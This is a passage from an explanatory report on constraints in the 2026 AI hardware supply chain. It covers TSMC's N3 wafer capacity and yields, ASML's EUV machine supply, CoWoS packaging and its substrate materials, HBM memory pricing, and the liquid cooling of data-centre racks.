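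These defect rates are round numbers, not TSMC's own figures. The model underestimates yield, partly because real defects tend to cluster. Several often land on the same die, leaving others untouched. A common model that allows for moderate clustering gives a yield of 51% instead of 45%.

Designers can also salvage dies that are partly faulty. The H100's die, for example, has 144 blocks of arithmetic circuits, but NVIDIA sells it with 132 switched on, so up to 12 can be defective. If repeated blocks take up 60% of the 800 mm² die and there are always enough spares, only the other 320 mm² has to be free of defects. The yield then rises to e^(−0.32), or about 73%, and the wafer gives 47 usable dies, enough for 23 GPUs.

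### Cleanroom space, machines and time

A factory's output depends on how many machines it holds and how much work each wafer needs from them. Both the building and the machines can limit output.

Chipmaking machines stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and a floor isolated from vibration. Once the hall is full, a chipmaker has to build another before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this limit kept TSMC from simply starting more N3 wafers, and that for two years the company would not be able to add enough capacity to meet demand.

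Wafers go through many kinds of machine, and the kind with the least capacity limits the factory's output. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC puts extra money into whichever machines are the bottleneck. These are not always the lithography machines, but lithography machines are among the hardest to replace because only one company supplies EUV machines.

Processing time determines how soon new wafers come out, but not directly how many come out each month. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month and takes three and a half months to process each one has about 35,000 in progress, but it still finishes 10,000 a month. However, a process with more steps takes up more machine time per wafer. If a new version needs 25 EUV exposures per wafer instead of 20, the same EUV machines can handle only 80% as many wafers.

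Materials did not seem to limit chip production in 2026. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that conflict in the Middle East might raise the price of some chemicals and gases. It expected no near-term effect on production because it had several suppliers and a stock of helium and hydrogen.

### Why AI chips converged on N3

N3 went into commercial use in 2023, mostly for phones and personal computers. According to Chiam and colleagues, the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. Its successor, N3E, uses far fewer EUV layers and is cheaper to make. By 2026 all the main accelerator designers had moved or were moving to N3.

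| Company | Chip | Process |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Rubin GPU and Vera CPU | N3P |
| Google | TPU v7 | N3E |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P |
| AMD | MI350X | N3 |
| AMD | MI400 | N3 for supporting dies, N2 for compute dies |

The designers had few alternatives to TSMC's N3 process. Chiam and colleagues see TSMC as clearly ahead of its only competitors, Intel and Samsung. TSMC's next process, N2, entered high-volume production only in the last quarter of 2025, which was late for large chips due to ship in 2026. The yield table also suggests that an 800 mm² die needs a more mature process than a phone chip does. N3 was therefore the most advanced process ready for large dies, and several companies moved to it at about the same time.

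Other chips in the racks add to the demand for 3-nanometre processes, including Rubin's NVLink switches, the newest network switches and the chips that process optical signals. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, counting networking chips and CPUs as well as accelerators, and 86% in 2027. These forecasts come from SemiAnalysis's own model and were made before TSMC announced its latest expansion plans.

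Later reports support the claim of a shortage, though not the exact percentages. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that TSMC had raised N3 capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. In July, an analyst suggested to Wei that demand for TSMC's most advanced processes was 30–50% above supply. Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". In mid-September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3 was still in short supply and that Amazon's chip unit had obtained a larger share.

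N3 production was nevertheless growing quickly. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that N3 accounted for 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter and 33% in the third. TSMC's total revenue rose by 30% over the same period, so N3 sales grew by roughly 70% in half a year. Higher prices probably explain some of that growth, but not most of it.

Wei said in July that AI data centres had also caused a shortage of power-management chips, which TSMC makes on processes as old as 180 nanometres. New N3 factories would not ease this shortage.

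### Diverting wafers from phones

AI companies could also outbid phone makers for N3 wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated phone makers' share for 2026 at 437,000 wafers, and the table shows their calculation of what AI companies could make from part of that share.

| Share of phone wafers diverted | Wafers | More Rubin GPUs | or more TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |
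| 25% | about 109,000 | about 700,000 | about 1.5 million |

The larger case implies about six Rubin GPUs per wafer, fewer than half of the 14 that the yield example gives before salvage. Chiam and colleagues do not explain how they converted wafers into GPUs. NVIDIA would take almost ten months to ship 700,000 GPUs at the rate it was shipping Vera Rubin racks at the start of December 2026.

The gain is smaller relative to all the wafers AI already uses. At the capacity TechNode reports, TSMC makes about 2 million N3 wafers a year, of which AI would take nearly 1.2 million. Giving AI a quarter of the phone wafers would increase its supply by about 9%, and giving it all of them would add less than 40%. The possible gain also shrinks as AI's share of output grows. If AI takes 86% of output in 2027, giving it the remaining 14% would increase its supply by only about a sixth.

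TSMC cannot turn a half-finished phone wafer into GPUs, so only new wafers can be diverted. Phone makers would also have to cancel orders or lose their allocation. Chiam and colleagues expected some cancellations because expensive memory was raising phone prices. Phone makers had placed their orders expecting sales to grow slightly in 2026, but there were already signs of a fall of more than 10%.

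It is less clear whether TSMC actively favours AI companies. Chiam and colleagues write that AI companies were getting clear priority over consumer electronics, but TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites" among customers. Its revenue from smartphone chips fell by 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, rose by 20% in each. This is consistent with a policy of giving AI priority, but weak phone sales would have much the same effect. According to Wei, the most expensive phones were still selling well in April. In September, Chen's sources named Apple alongside NVIDIA as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced capacity.

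Some phone makers are also moving to N2, which frees N3 wafers without reducing phone production. TSMC expects its capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027.

### TSMC's new factories

TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it has reached the planned level, and it reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process, which needs to be close to the company's research staff. It made an exception for N3, announcing three more factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, in April 2026 and a fourth in October. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026) gives the dates when volume production starts.

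Wei said in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The last column below adds those one to two years to each production start date.

| N3 factory | Volume production starts | Full output at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 | 2028–2029 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 | 2028–2029 |
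| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 | 2029–2030 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 | 2029–2030 |

The Arizona date is slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. The building was finished by April 2026, and workers were installing machines in October. The additional Tainan factory is due to start production less than two years after its announcement. That is shorter than Wei's usual figure and suggests some of the work had already begun.

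New N3 factories will therefore add little to supply in 2027, even if they all open on time. Wei told analysts in April that supply would remain very tight that year. In the meantime, TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre processes to N3 and moving some N3 steps to factories for older processes. It is also closing two old factories that work with smaller wafers, partly to use their space for advanced production. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push N3 output above the factories' official capacity in the second half of 2026.

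TSMC could not convert too many machines without reducing the supply of other AI chips. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use a process from the 5-nanometre generation, and Chiam and colleagues expected them to outsell Rubin in 2026. Converting machines should become easier as customers switch to Rubin.

TSMC's wider programme has nearly 20 plants under way, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That total includes packaging plants and factories for newer processes, so it is a poor guide to the supply of N3 wafers. TSMC was also looking at sites in Texas and talking to Elon Musk's chip project, Terafab, about using space there. Musk hopes to start volume production at Terafab in the second half of 2028 but has acknowledged that the schedule is very uncertain.

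TSMC's spending has risen steeply. It invested $101 billion in the three years to 2025 and planned $52–56 billion for 2026 alone. It raised the 2026 figure to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October. About 70–80% of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes. Wei attributed the July increase first to growing demand and second to higher machine prices, so part of it will not buy more capacity. Most of the money will affect output only in later years.

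### ASML and the supply of EUV machines

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and planned to make about 65 in 2026. In July it said it would raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into a further 30% for 2028. The two increases would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

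On 14 October, ASML (2026) announced that even these increases would not fully meet customer demand in either year. It was trying to find more capacity for 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) puts the possible addition at about a dozen machines, roughly 11% more than planned. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. The company is trying to assemble each machine faster and has begun building a second site in the Netherlands, whose first phase will not open until 2029.

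A rough calculation shows how much a machine contributes. ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, can process up to 230 wafers an hour, or about 166,000 exposures in a 30-day month. Suppose that maintenance, waiting and slower exposures reduce this to a third, and that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. (Both numbers are assumptions.) Then

166,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 20 ≈ 2,800 wafers a month

At that rate, the 65 machines of 2026 could support about 180,000 wafers a month, slightly more than TSMC's N3 capacity in the second quarter. TSMC will get only some of those machines, and it also needs machines for N2. Memory makers, which also use EUV, accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. But machines last many years, so each year's deliveries add to those already in use. A shortfall at ASML limits how fast chipmakers can expand, but they can still expand a great deal.

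#### More output without more machines

Chipmakers can also buy upgrades from ASML that let their installed machines process more wafers per hour. Upgrades need no extra cleanroom space and take effect much sooner than a new machine, which has a lead time of more than a year (Jacob, 2026, *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*). ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than it had forecast, which the company attributed to strong demand for upgrades.

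New models raise output in the same way. The NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, about 13% more than the current model. Tom's Hardware calculates that one machine running at full speed could make 21,600 more exposures a month, which under the assumptions above would be enough for about 360 more wafers a month. In a factory with 60 machines, a 13% speed-up would add as much output as about eight new machines.

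That holds only if EUV, and not etching for example, is what limits the factory.

ASML's newest lithography machine, High-NA EUV, will not relieve the shortage soon. TSMC does not plan to use it in mass production until about 2030. It prints finer details than a standard EUV machine but costs twice as much, about $400 million. It also prints a smaller area in each exposure, about 430 mm² compared with 860 mm² for a standard machine. An 800 mm² die would need two exposures joined very precisely, or would have to be split into smaller dies, which would need more packaging.

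#### Will TSMC run short of machines?

In July, TSMC told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it works with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Both this statement and ASML's announcement three months later could be right, though they seem to conflict. Euronext's *asml capacity upgrade soothes ai chip bottleneck fears* reported that by July customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through 2027. TSMC is ASML's top customer and plans years ahead, so it has probably reserved the machines for its announced factories. A newcomer such as Terafab, or a chipmaker that decides to expand late, is more likely to be unable to get machines.

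ASML has not said how large the shortfall will be, and its forecast depends on customers carrying out their plans. It now asks for down payments that its finance chief described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, which makes the orders more credible than the informal forecasts customers often give suppliers. ASML also has a reason not to overstate demand, since it would be left with unused capacity if the orders disappeared.

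For N3 in 2027, cleanroom space looks like a tighter limit than EUV machines, because TSMC cannot install machines in unfinished factories. The supply of EUV machines could matter more from 2028, when more factories will be ready and TSMC, its competitors and the memory makers will all be trying to equip them. TSMC could run short of machines then if it decides to build more than it has announced.

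## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A GPU die is of little use until a packaging line joins it to its memory. In late 2026, both packaging and memory were scarce. TSMC can expand its packaging lines faster than memory makers can build factories, but memory makers can divert capacity from phones and PCs to AI.

### How CoWoS works

The name of TSMC's process, CoWoS, is short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which describes the order of assembly:

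1. A factory makes interposers, thin pieces of silicon filled with wiring, side by side on a wafer.
2. Bonding machines place the processor dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and join them to it through thousands of microscopic solder bumps.
3. A saw separates the assemblies, and another machine mounts each one on a substrate, a small board that connects the fine wiring to the coarser contacts of an ordinary circuit board.
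4. Test machines check that the finished package works.

HBM needs an interposer because it has far more connections than a circuit board could fit in the same space. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, so Rubin's eight stacks need more than 16,000. An interposer's layout depends on the number, size and position of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. A company therefore can't use interposers made for another company's chip.

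In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon, which is hard to manufacture at large sizes. CoWoS-L uses a different base material and embeds small silicon bridges where chips need dense connections. NVIDIA and AMD use CoWoS-L for their accelerators, and the research firm TrendForce expects it to remain the main packaging method for AI chips until 2028, according to UDN's *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*.

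### Why one fault can waste a whole package

After bonding, it is very hard to remove one part without damaging the others, so a single fault usually ruins the package. Manufacturers test dies and HBM stacks beforehand, but the tests miss some faults and bonding can cause new ones. If a package has n parts, and each has the same independent chance p of working after assembly, then

package yield = pⁿ

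A Rubin package has 12 parts, including its eight HBM stacks. TSMC plans packages for 2028 with 20 processor dies and 20 HBM stacks.

| Chance that each part works | Yield with 12 parts | Yield with 40 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 67% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

TSMC says its largest packages in production have a yield above 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Each has an area of 5.5 reticles, where one reticle is the area of a single lithography exposure. For a 12-part package to reach a 98% yield, each part needs a yield of about 99.8%.

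Small differences in yield matter when memory is scarce. To produce 100,000 good Rubin packages at a 98% yield, TSMC would lose about 2,000 packages and the 16,000 HBM stacks in them. At 90%, it would lose about 11,000 packages and 89,000 stacks.

Larger packages also warp more as they heat up and cool down. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相！* (大原, 2026) cites several unnamed sources who say warping ruined NVIDIA's original design for Rubin Ultra, which put four GPU dies on a 9.5-reticle base. The base reportedly bent in several directions, and dies and wiring came loose. After two rounds of prototypes failed, NVIDIA reportedly moved to a different design. If this account is right, the 98% yield at 5.5 reticles is a poor predictor of how well the larger packages will work.

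Testing is also taking longer. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell GPUs take three to four times as long to test as the older Hopper generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Even at seven times, test time per unit of memory bandwidth would rise by only about a fifth, because a Rubin GPU has about 5.7 times the bandwidth of a Hopper-generation H100.

### The packaging shortage from 2023 to 2026

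CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). It was the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips in 2024 and much of 2025. In early 2026 supply was still about 20% short of demand, but TrendForce expected the gap to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year, according to figures that Cortex Advisory cites. Chiam and colleagues similarly described CoWoS in March as "tight but easing", and pointed out that TSMC's customers could turn to other packaging firms, as NVIDIA had done for some H200 GPUs intended for China.

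By October the outlook was worse. Tom's Hardware relayed reports that TSMC might raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, and that equipment lead times, previously three to six months, had grown to as long as eight. TSMC had reportedly ordered this year's machines without negotiating discounts. On 15 October, Wei said that CoWoS capacity was still short despite large expansions every year, according to NOWnews.

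The March assessment was reasonable at the time, but demand grew faster than expected. By July, TSMC's estimate of its company-wide equipment needs had risen to 1.9 times the original figure. Server CPUs and custom AI chips were also competing with GPUs for CoWoS. In September, the research firm Counterpoint estimated that the gap would stay near 20% in 2026 and narrow to about 10% in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*. If the two firms measure the gap the same way, the improvement is about a year late.

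The possible price rise is weaker evidence of a shortage than the lead times, and TSMC has not confirmed it. It would also do little to reduce demand. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up about 18% of the four largest designers' spending on AI chip components in 2024. At that share, a 20% increase in packaging prices would have added less than 4% to the total.

Sources give conflicting estimates of TSMC's capacity. The table includes one that Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* attributes to the newspaper China Times, and one that TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* attributes to other Taiwanese press reports.

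| Origin of the estimate | Relayed by | Wafers a month in 2026 | Wafers a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, mid-2026 | Cortex Advisory | 120,000–140,000 at year-end | not given |
| Industry estimates cited by TrendForce, October | Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 |
| China Times, October | Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | 200,000 in 2027 |
| Taiwanese press | TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at year-end | 260,000 at the end of 2028 |

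The lowest figure for 2026 may be an average for the year. For 2027, the two October estimates imply growth of 54% and 114%. TSMC itself said in May that its advanced packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, which is between those two rates.

The number of packages TSMC can make depends on interposer size as well as wafer supply, because larger interposers take up more of each wafer. A 300 mm wafer fits about ten square interposers of 5.5 reticles, but only three of 14 reticles, the size planned for 2028. TSMC is developing a version of its packaging process that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers, which it hopes will lower costs.

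### Substrates, insulating film and glass cloth

The substrate, the last layer of the package, depends on materials that very few companies supply. *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chairman of Unimicron, a large Taiwanese substrate maker, described critical shortages of substrates and their materials.

A substrate has a stiff core with layers of copper wiring on both sides. Sheets of Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), each about 10 micrometres thick, insulate the copper layers from each other. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for seasoning, says it has about 95% of the market. The most advanced designs have gone from three layers of film on each side to 11 or 13, according to Exame's *O tempero que sustenta a IA* (2026).

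Substrates are also getting larger. TSMC's 9.5-reticle packages, due in 2027, will probably need substrates of 120 by 150 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A substrate of that size with 12 layers on each side would use about 0.43 square metres of film.

Ajinomoto raised the price of ABF by 30% from the third quarter of 2026. 自由財經's *Palliser點火成功？* reports that the market expected this to add 3–6% to substrate prices, which implies that the film makes up 10–20% of a substrate's cost. Substrate makers can absorb or pass on that increase, but they will find it harder to get more film. Analysts expect the shortage to grow in 2027 and 2028, and Ajinomoto's next factory will not start production until 2032, though the company had already begun expanding three years earlier.

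The core contains T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little when heated and so keeps the substrate flat. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports that the Japanese company Nittobo supplies roughly 90% of it. T-glass prices have risen by 20–30%, and lead times for the laminates that contain it have increased from 8–10 weeks to more than 20.

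Figures from the research firm Prismark show less dependence on Nittobo. In early 2026, Nittobo's four main competitors together had 60–70% as much capacity as Nittobo, which would give Nittobo about 60% of the total, according to ZDNet Korea's *프리스마크 "日닛토보 T-글래스 공급부족 갈수록 커진다"*. But NVIDIA, Google and Amazon accepted only Nittobo's cloth, and a Korean circuit-board source said the competitors' technology was far behind. Approving a second supplier could therefore relieve the shortage sooner than building a new Nittobo factory.

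Nittobo's expansion in Fukushima should begin to add supply in mid-2027. In November 2026, the company announced further investment to raise its capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). Earlier, in June 2026, Wang reported that supply would remain short through 2027 (*High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*).

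TrendForce wrote in April that NVIDIA had reserved large amounts of T-glass, substrates, HBM and CoWoS capacity early, while Google and others were late to secure critical parts, which hurt their growth. Substrate materials may therefore limit Google's output even if they do not limit NVIDIA's.

### Alternatives to TSMC's packaging lines

The quickest alternative is to use outside packaging firms. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor already take work that TSMC cannot handle. They can add bonding and testing capacity, but their packages need the same HBM and substrate materials. Location is also a limitation, because TSMC makes GPU wafers in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor's American lines for CoWoS-compatible work should open in 2028 and TSMC's own in 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New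 York*.

Intel's alternative design, EMIB, places small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a large interposer, which should make it cheaper. The newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to shorten signal paths. TrendForce expects Google to adopt it in 2027 and says Amazon is testing EMIB.

Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel could package the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028, TecnoAndroid reports. The 2027 figure is 7–10% of TSMC's expected capacity, close to the gap that Counterpoint forecasts for that year. EMIB-T could therefore fill most of that gap if Intel can increase production on schedule.

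EMIB-T's yield is a concern. In May, Chang and Chao relayed reports that put it at about 90%. At that yield, each working accelerator would use about 9% more HBM and processor dies than at TSMC's 98%. Intel's chief executive said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield targets and that the company was preparing for customers' 2027 products, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. In October, Wei hinted that TSMC would help customers who could not get enough packaging from Intel. It is unclear how much TSMC could help, because its own lines are full.

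On 8 October, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries announced a five-year, $2 billion agreement to make silicon interposers for TSMC in New York State. Volume production will not begin until the first half of 2028, and the companies have not disclosed how many interposers the agreement covers. It does not directly add capacity for bonding, substrates or testing. According to Tom's Hardware, the interposers are for CoWoS-S, whereas NVIDIA's and AMD's current accelerators use CoWoS-L. The agreement may free some of TSMC's equipment for other work, but it is unlikely to increase the supply of GPUs much.

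### How HBM is stacked

An HBM stack is made of DRAM dies, the same kind of memory that computers and phones use. Manufacturers etch holes through the silicon, fill them with copper and grind the wafer to a fraction of its original thickness. They then stack and bond the dies on a base die that controls the stack and communicates with the processor. Rubin's 36 GB stacks have 12 memory dies of 3 GB each.

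HBM needs more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM because the vertical connections and the many data lines take up space on each die. Stacking also increases losses because one faulty die can ruin the whole stack. As a hypothetical example, suppose an HBM die needs twice the area per bit and each die in a 12-die stack has a 97% chance of surviving assembly. Only 0.97¹², or 69%, of the stacks work, so each usable bit takes 2 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 2.9 times as much wafer area as in ordinary DRAM. With 16 dies, the figure would be about 3.3.

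Chiam and colleagues put the actual ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4 and higher still with HBM4E. Speed requirements can raise it further because manufacturers must reject stacks that are too slow. NVIDIA's original target of 22 TB/s for Rubin required each data line to carry about 10.7 billion bits a second. The revised target of 19.2 TB/s lowers that to 9.4 billion, which should allow more stacks to qualify.

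At the start of December, NVIDIA was shipping 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, which together contain about 20.7 million GB of HBM. HBM takes four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers could have produced about 83 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 5.2 million laptops with 16 GB each. The racks' CPUs can use up to another 54 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 3.4 million more laptops.

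### How HBM made other memory more expensive

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that in 2026 HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM demand measured in bits. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, so that share requires 22–28% of all DRAM wafers. HBM was also taking up most of the new wafer capacity, which left little for other products as demand for server memory grew.

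Memory prices rose steeply. SK Hynix's average DRAM price increased by nearly 30% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 이, in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다*. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100–150 over the summer, and Apple, Sony and Nintendo also raised prices, according to VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027*. Samsung, which sells both memory and phones, made record profits in its chip division in the third quarter, while component costs contributed to a loss of 0.6 trillion won in its mobile and networks business, as Mathur (2026) reported in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*.

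High prices for ordinary DRAM also made HBM less attractive to produce. Suppose a wafer yields either 4,000 GB of ordinary DRAM or 1,000 GB of HBM. If ordinary DRAM sells for $5 per GB, HBM must sell for $20 per GB to bring in the same $20,000. If the price of ordinary DRAM triples to $15, HBM must sell for $60, plus the cost of stacking. But HBM makers had agreed their 2026 prices in advance. Chiam and colleagues wrote that by March, profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on HBM, and that buyers who wanted more HBM would probably have to pay more.

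Buyers seem to be paying more for 2027 HBM supplies. SK Hynix has finished negotiating its main customers' HBM volumes and prices for that year, and its finance chief said they reflect the higher value of HBM4. DIGITIMES's *HBM4價格翻3倍 NVIDIA Vera Rubin機櫃成本上看910萬美元* (2026) reports that in June the investment bank Bernstein estimated that memory prices would raise the cost of a Vera Rubin rack to as much as $9.1 million in 2027. The article's headline describes a tripling of HBM4 prices. Price increases of that size would restore much of the incentive to make HBM.

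A class-action lawsuit alleges that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron contributed to the shortage by working together to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM, and that they shifted to HBM even though it earned less profit per die. The shift alone does not prove collusion, since a manufacturer might accept a lower margin for a year to keep a customer as large as NVIDIA.

### Memory supply in 2027

All three manufacturers expect the shortage to continue:

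- **SK Hynix** expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*.
- **Samsung** has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects the market to stay tight through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026).
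- **Micron** has sold most of its 2027 output and expects tighter supply in both 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*.

SK Hynix's statement that its memory is sold out is less firm than it sounds, because the sold-out volumes include sales still under discussion. SK Hynix (2026) reports long-term contracts for more than 50% of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company also said that HBM customers were requesting more than twice as much as it could supply, according to The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*. Some customers may be asking several suppliers for the same memory, which would exaggerate demand.

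Manufacturers also benefit when buyers expect a long shortage, because those buyers are more willing to sign contracts at high prices. However, in late October Khaleej Times reported that memory prices were rising more slowly, partly because high prices had weakened demand from phone and PC makers. Acer's chief executive expects PC prices to fall by late 2027 as more Chinese memory reaches the market.

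HBM supply can still grow considerably. Micron expects its total DRAM and flash shipments to increase by a percentage in the low-to-mid 20s in each of the next two years, with HBM growing faster than ordinary DRAM. Suppose HBM uses 25% of the industry's DRAM capacity in 2026, and total capacity grows by 23% in 2027. If HBM's share of that capacity grew by 54% in absolute terms, the lower estimate for CoWoS, capacity for ordinary DRAM would still rise by about 13%. If it grew by 114%, the higher estimate, capacity for ordinary DRAM would fall by about 7%. Newer HBM needs more wafer area per bit, which would make both outcomes worse for ordinary DRAM. Servers would also compete for what remained, so phone and PC makers could lose considerably more than 7% of their supply.

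## Heat: cooling the chip, the rack and the building

A finished rack can run only in a building that can remove its heat. Air can no longer cool the densest racks, which need liquid cooling. Developers now plan new AI data centres around liquid, but buildings that rely on air cooling are hard to adapt.

### How a chip overheats

A Rubin GPU has a thermal design power of 2,300 watts on its highest setting. The difficulty of removing that heat depends largely on the heat flux, the amount of heat that passes through each square centimetre of the chip. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (Ko, Sur and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 106 watts per cm² for AI chips. An 1,800-watt electric hob plate 18 cm across gives off about 7 watts per cm². Rubin's two large dies have a total area of about 17 cm², so their heat flux would be about 134 watts per cm² if they produced all the package's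 heat. The real average is lower because the memory produces some of it.

Junction temperature is the temperature of the transistors. *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature*, from the cooling manufacturer Vertiv, gives a typical limit of 105°C for the processor dies. The limit for HBM was 85°C in early generations and is 95°C in later ones. HBM can run 10°C hotter than that if it refreshes its contents twice as often, but this leaves less time for supplying data.

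When the junction temperature nears its limit, the GPU lowers its clock speed and voltage, which engineers call throttling. Lu, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETCInfer* that throttling delays the first token of an answer and every later one, and that prolonged throttling also ages the chip. Their software for air-cooled servers sets the room temperature, clock speed and batch size together. In tests that relied heavily on simulation, it reduced throttling by up to 93%.

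A chip can heat up faster than its cooling system reacts. A GPU may go from idle to full power in two or three seconds, whereas a cooling controller takes 30 to 50 seconds to detect the change and open a valve, according to *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (Sunkara, 2026). Sunkara estimates that an eight-GPU server absorbs 12,000 joules for each degree it warms. If the coolant stopped flowing, eight H100s at 700 watts each would warm the server by about half a degree per second, taking it from Sunkara's target of 62°C to the throttling point of 78°C in about 34 seconds.

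Sunkara proposes warning the cooling system when the scheduler is about to start a job. In simulation, this reduced the share of time that racks spent above the limit from 45% to 19%, but required about 25% more pumping. A real operator would not accept a system that overheated 45% of the time, so the simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. Operators can also keep the coolant flowing faster than the current load requires.

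### From the transistor to the outdoor air

Heat leaves a liquid-cooled rack in four steps:

1. It passes from the transistors through the silicon and a thin layer of heat-conducting material into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside.
2. Coolant flows through the channels and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger.
3. In the heat exchanger, the heat passes through metal into a second loop of water that runs through the building. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates.
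4. The second loop carries the heat to a cooler outside.

The outdoor cooler may be one of three kinds. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow air over pipes. A cooling tower also evaporates water, which makes it more effective in hot weather. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that can cool water below the outdoor temperature, but it uses much more electricity than fans.

Heat flows only from a warmer place to a cooler one, so each step needs a temperature difference. The table tracks Rubin's coolant at the highest temperature NVIDIA allows. The rack temperatures come from NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, and the chip limits are Vertiv's typical values, which may differ from Rubin's.

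| Point on the path | Temperature | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die, at its limit | 105°C | Vertiv |
| HBM, at its limit with normal refreshing | 95°C | Vertiv |
| Coolant leaving the rack | about 55°C | NVIDIA |
| Coolant entering the rack | 45°C | NVIDIA |
| Building water entering the distribution unit | 43°C | 2°C lower, as in Ko and colleagues' example |
| Warmest outdoor air that a dry cooler can use | 38°C | an assumed difference of 5°C |

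### How much coolant a rack needs

A single equation gives the flow that a rack requires:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree. NVIDIA's coolant is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, which has a specific heat of about 3.9 kilojoules. The server maker Supermicro, in Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. With a 10°C rise, the flow is

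227 ÷ (3.9 × 10) ≈ 5.8 kg per second

or about 345 litres a minute. Allowing the coolant to warm by 20°C would halve the flow, but the last parts it reached would run hotter.

Air needs far more volume. A cubic metre weighs about 1.2 kg and has a specific heat of about 1.0 kilojoule per kg, so with a 15°C rise the flow is

227 ÷ (1.2 × 1.0 × 15) ≈ 12.6 m³ per second

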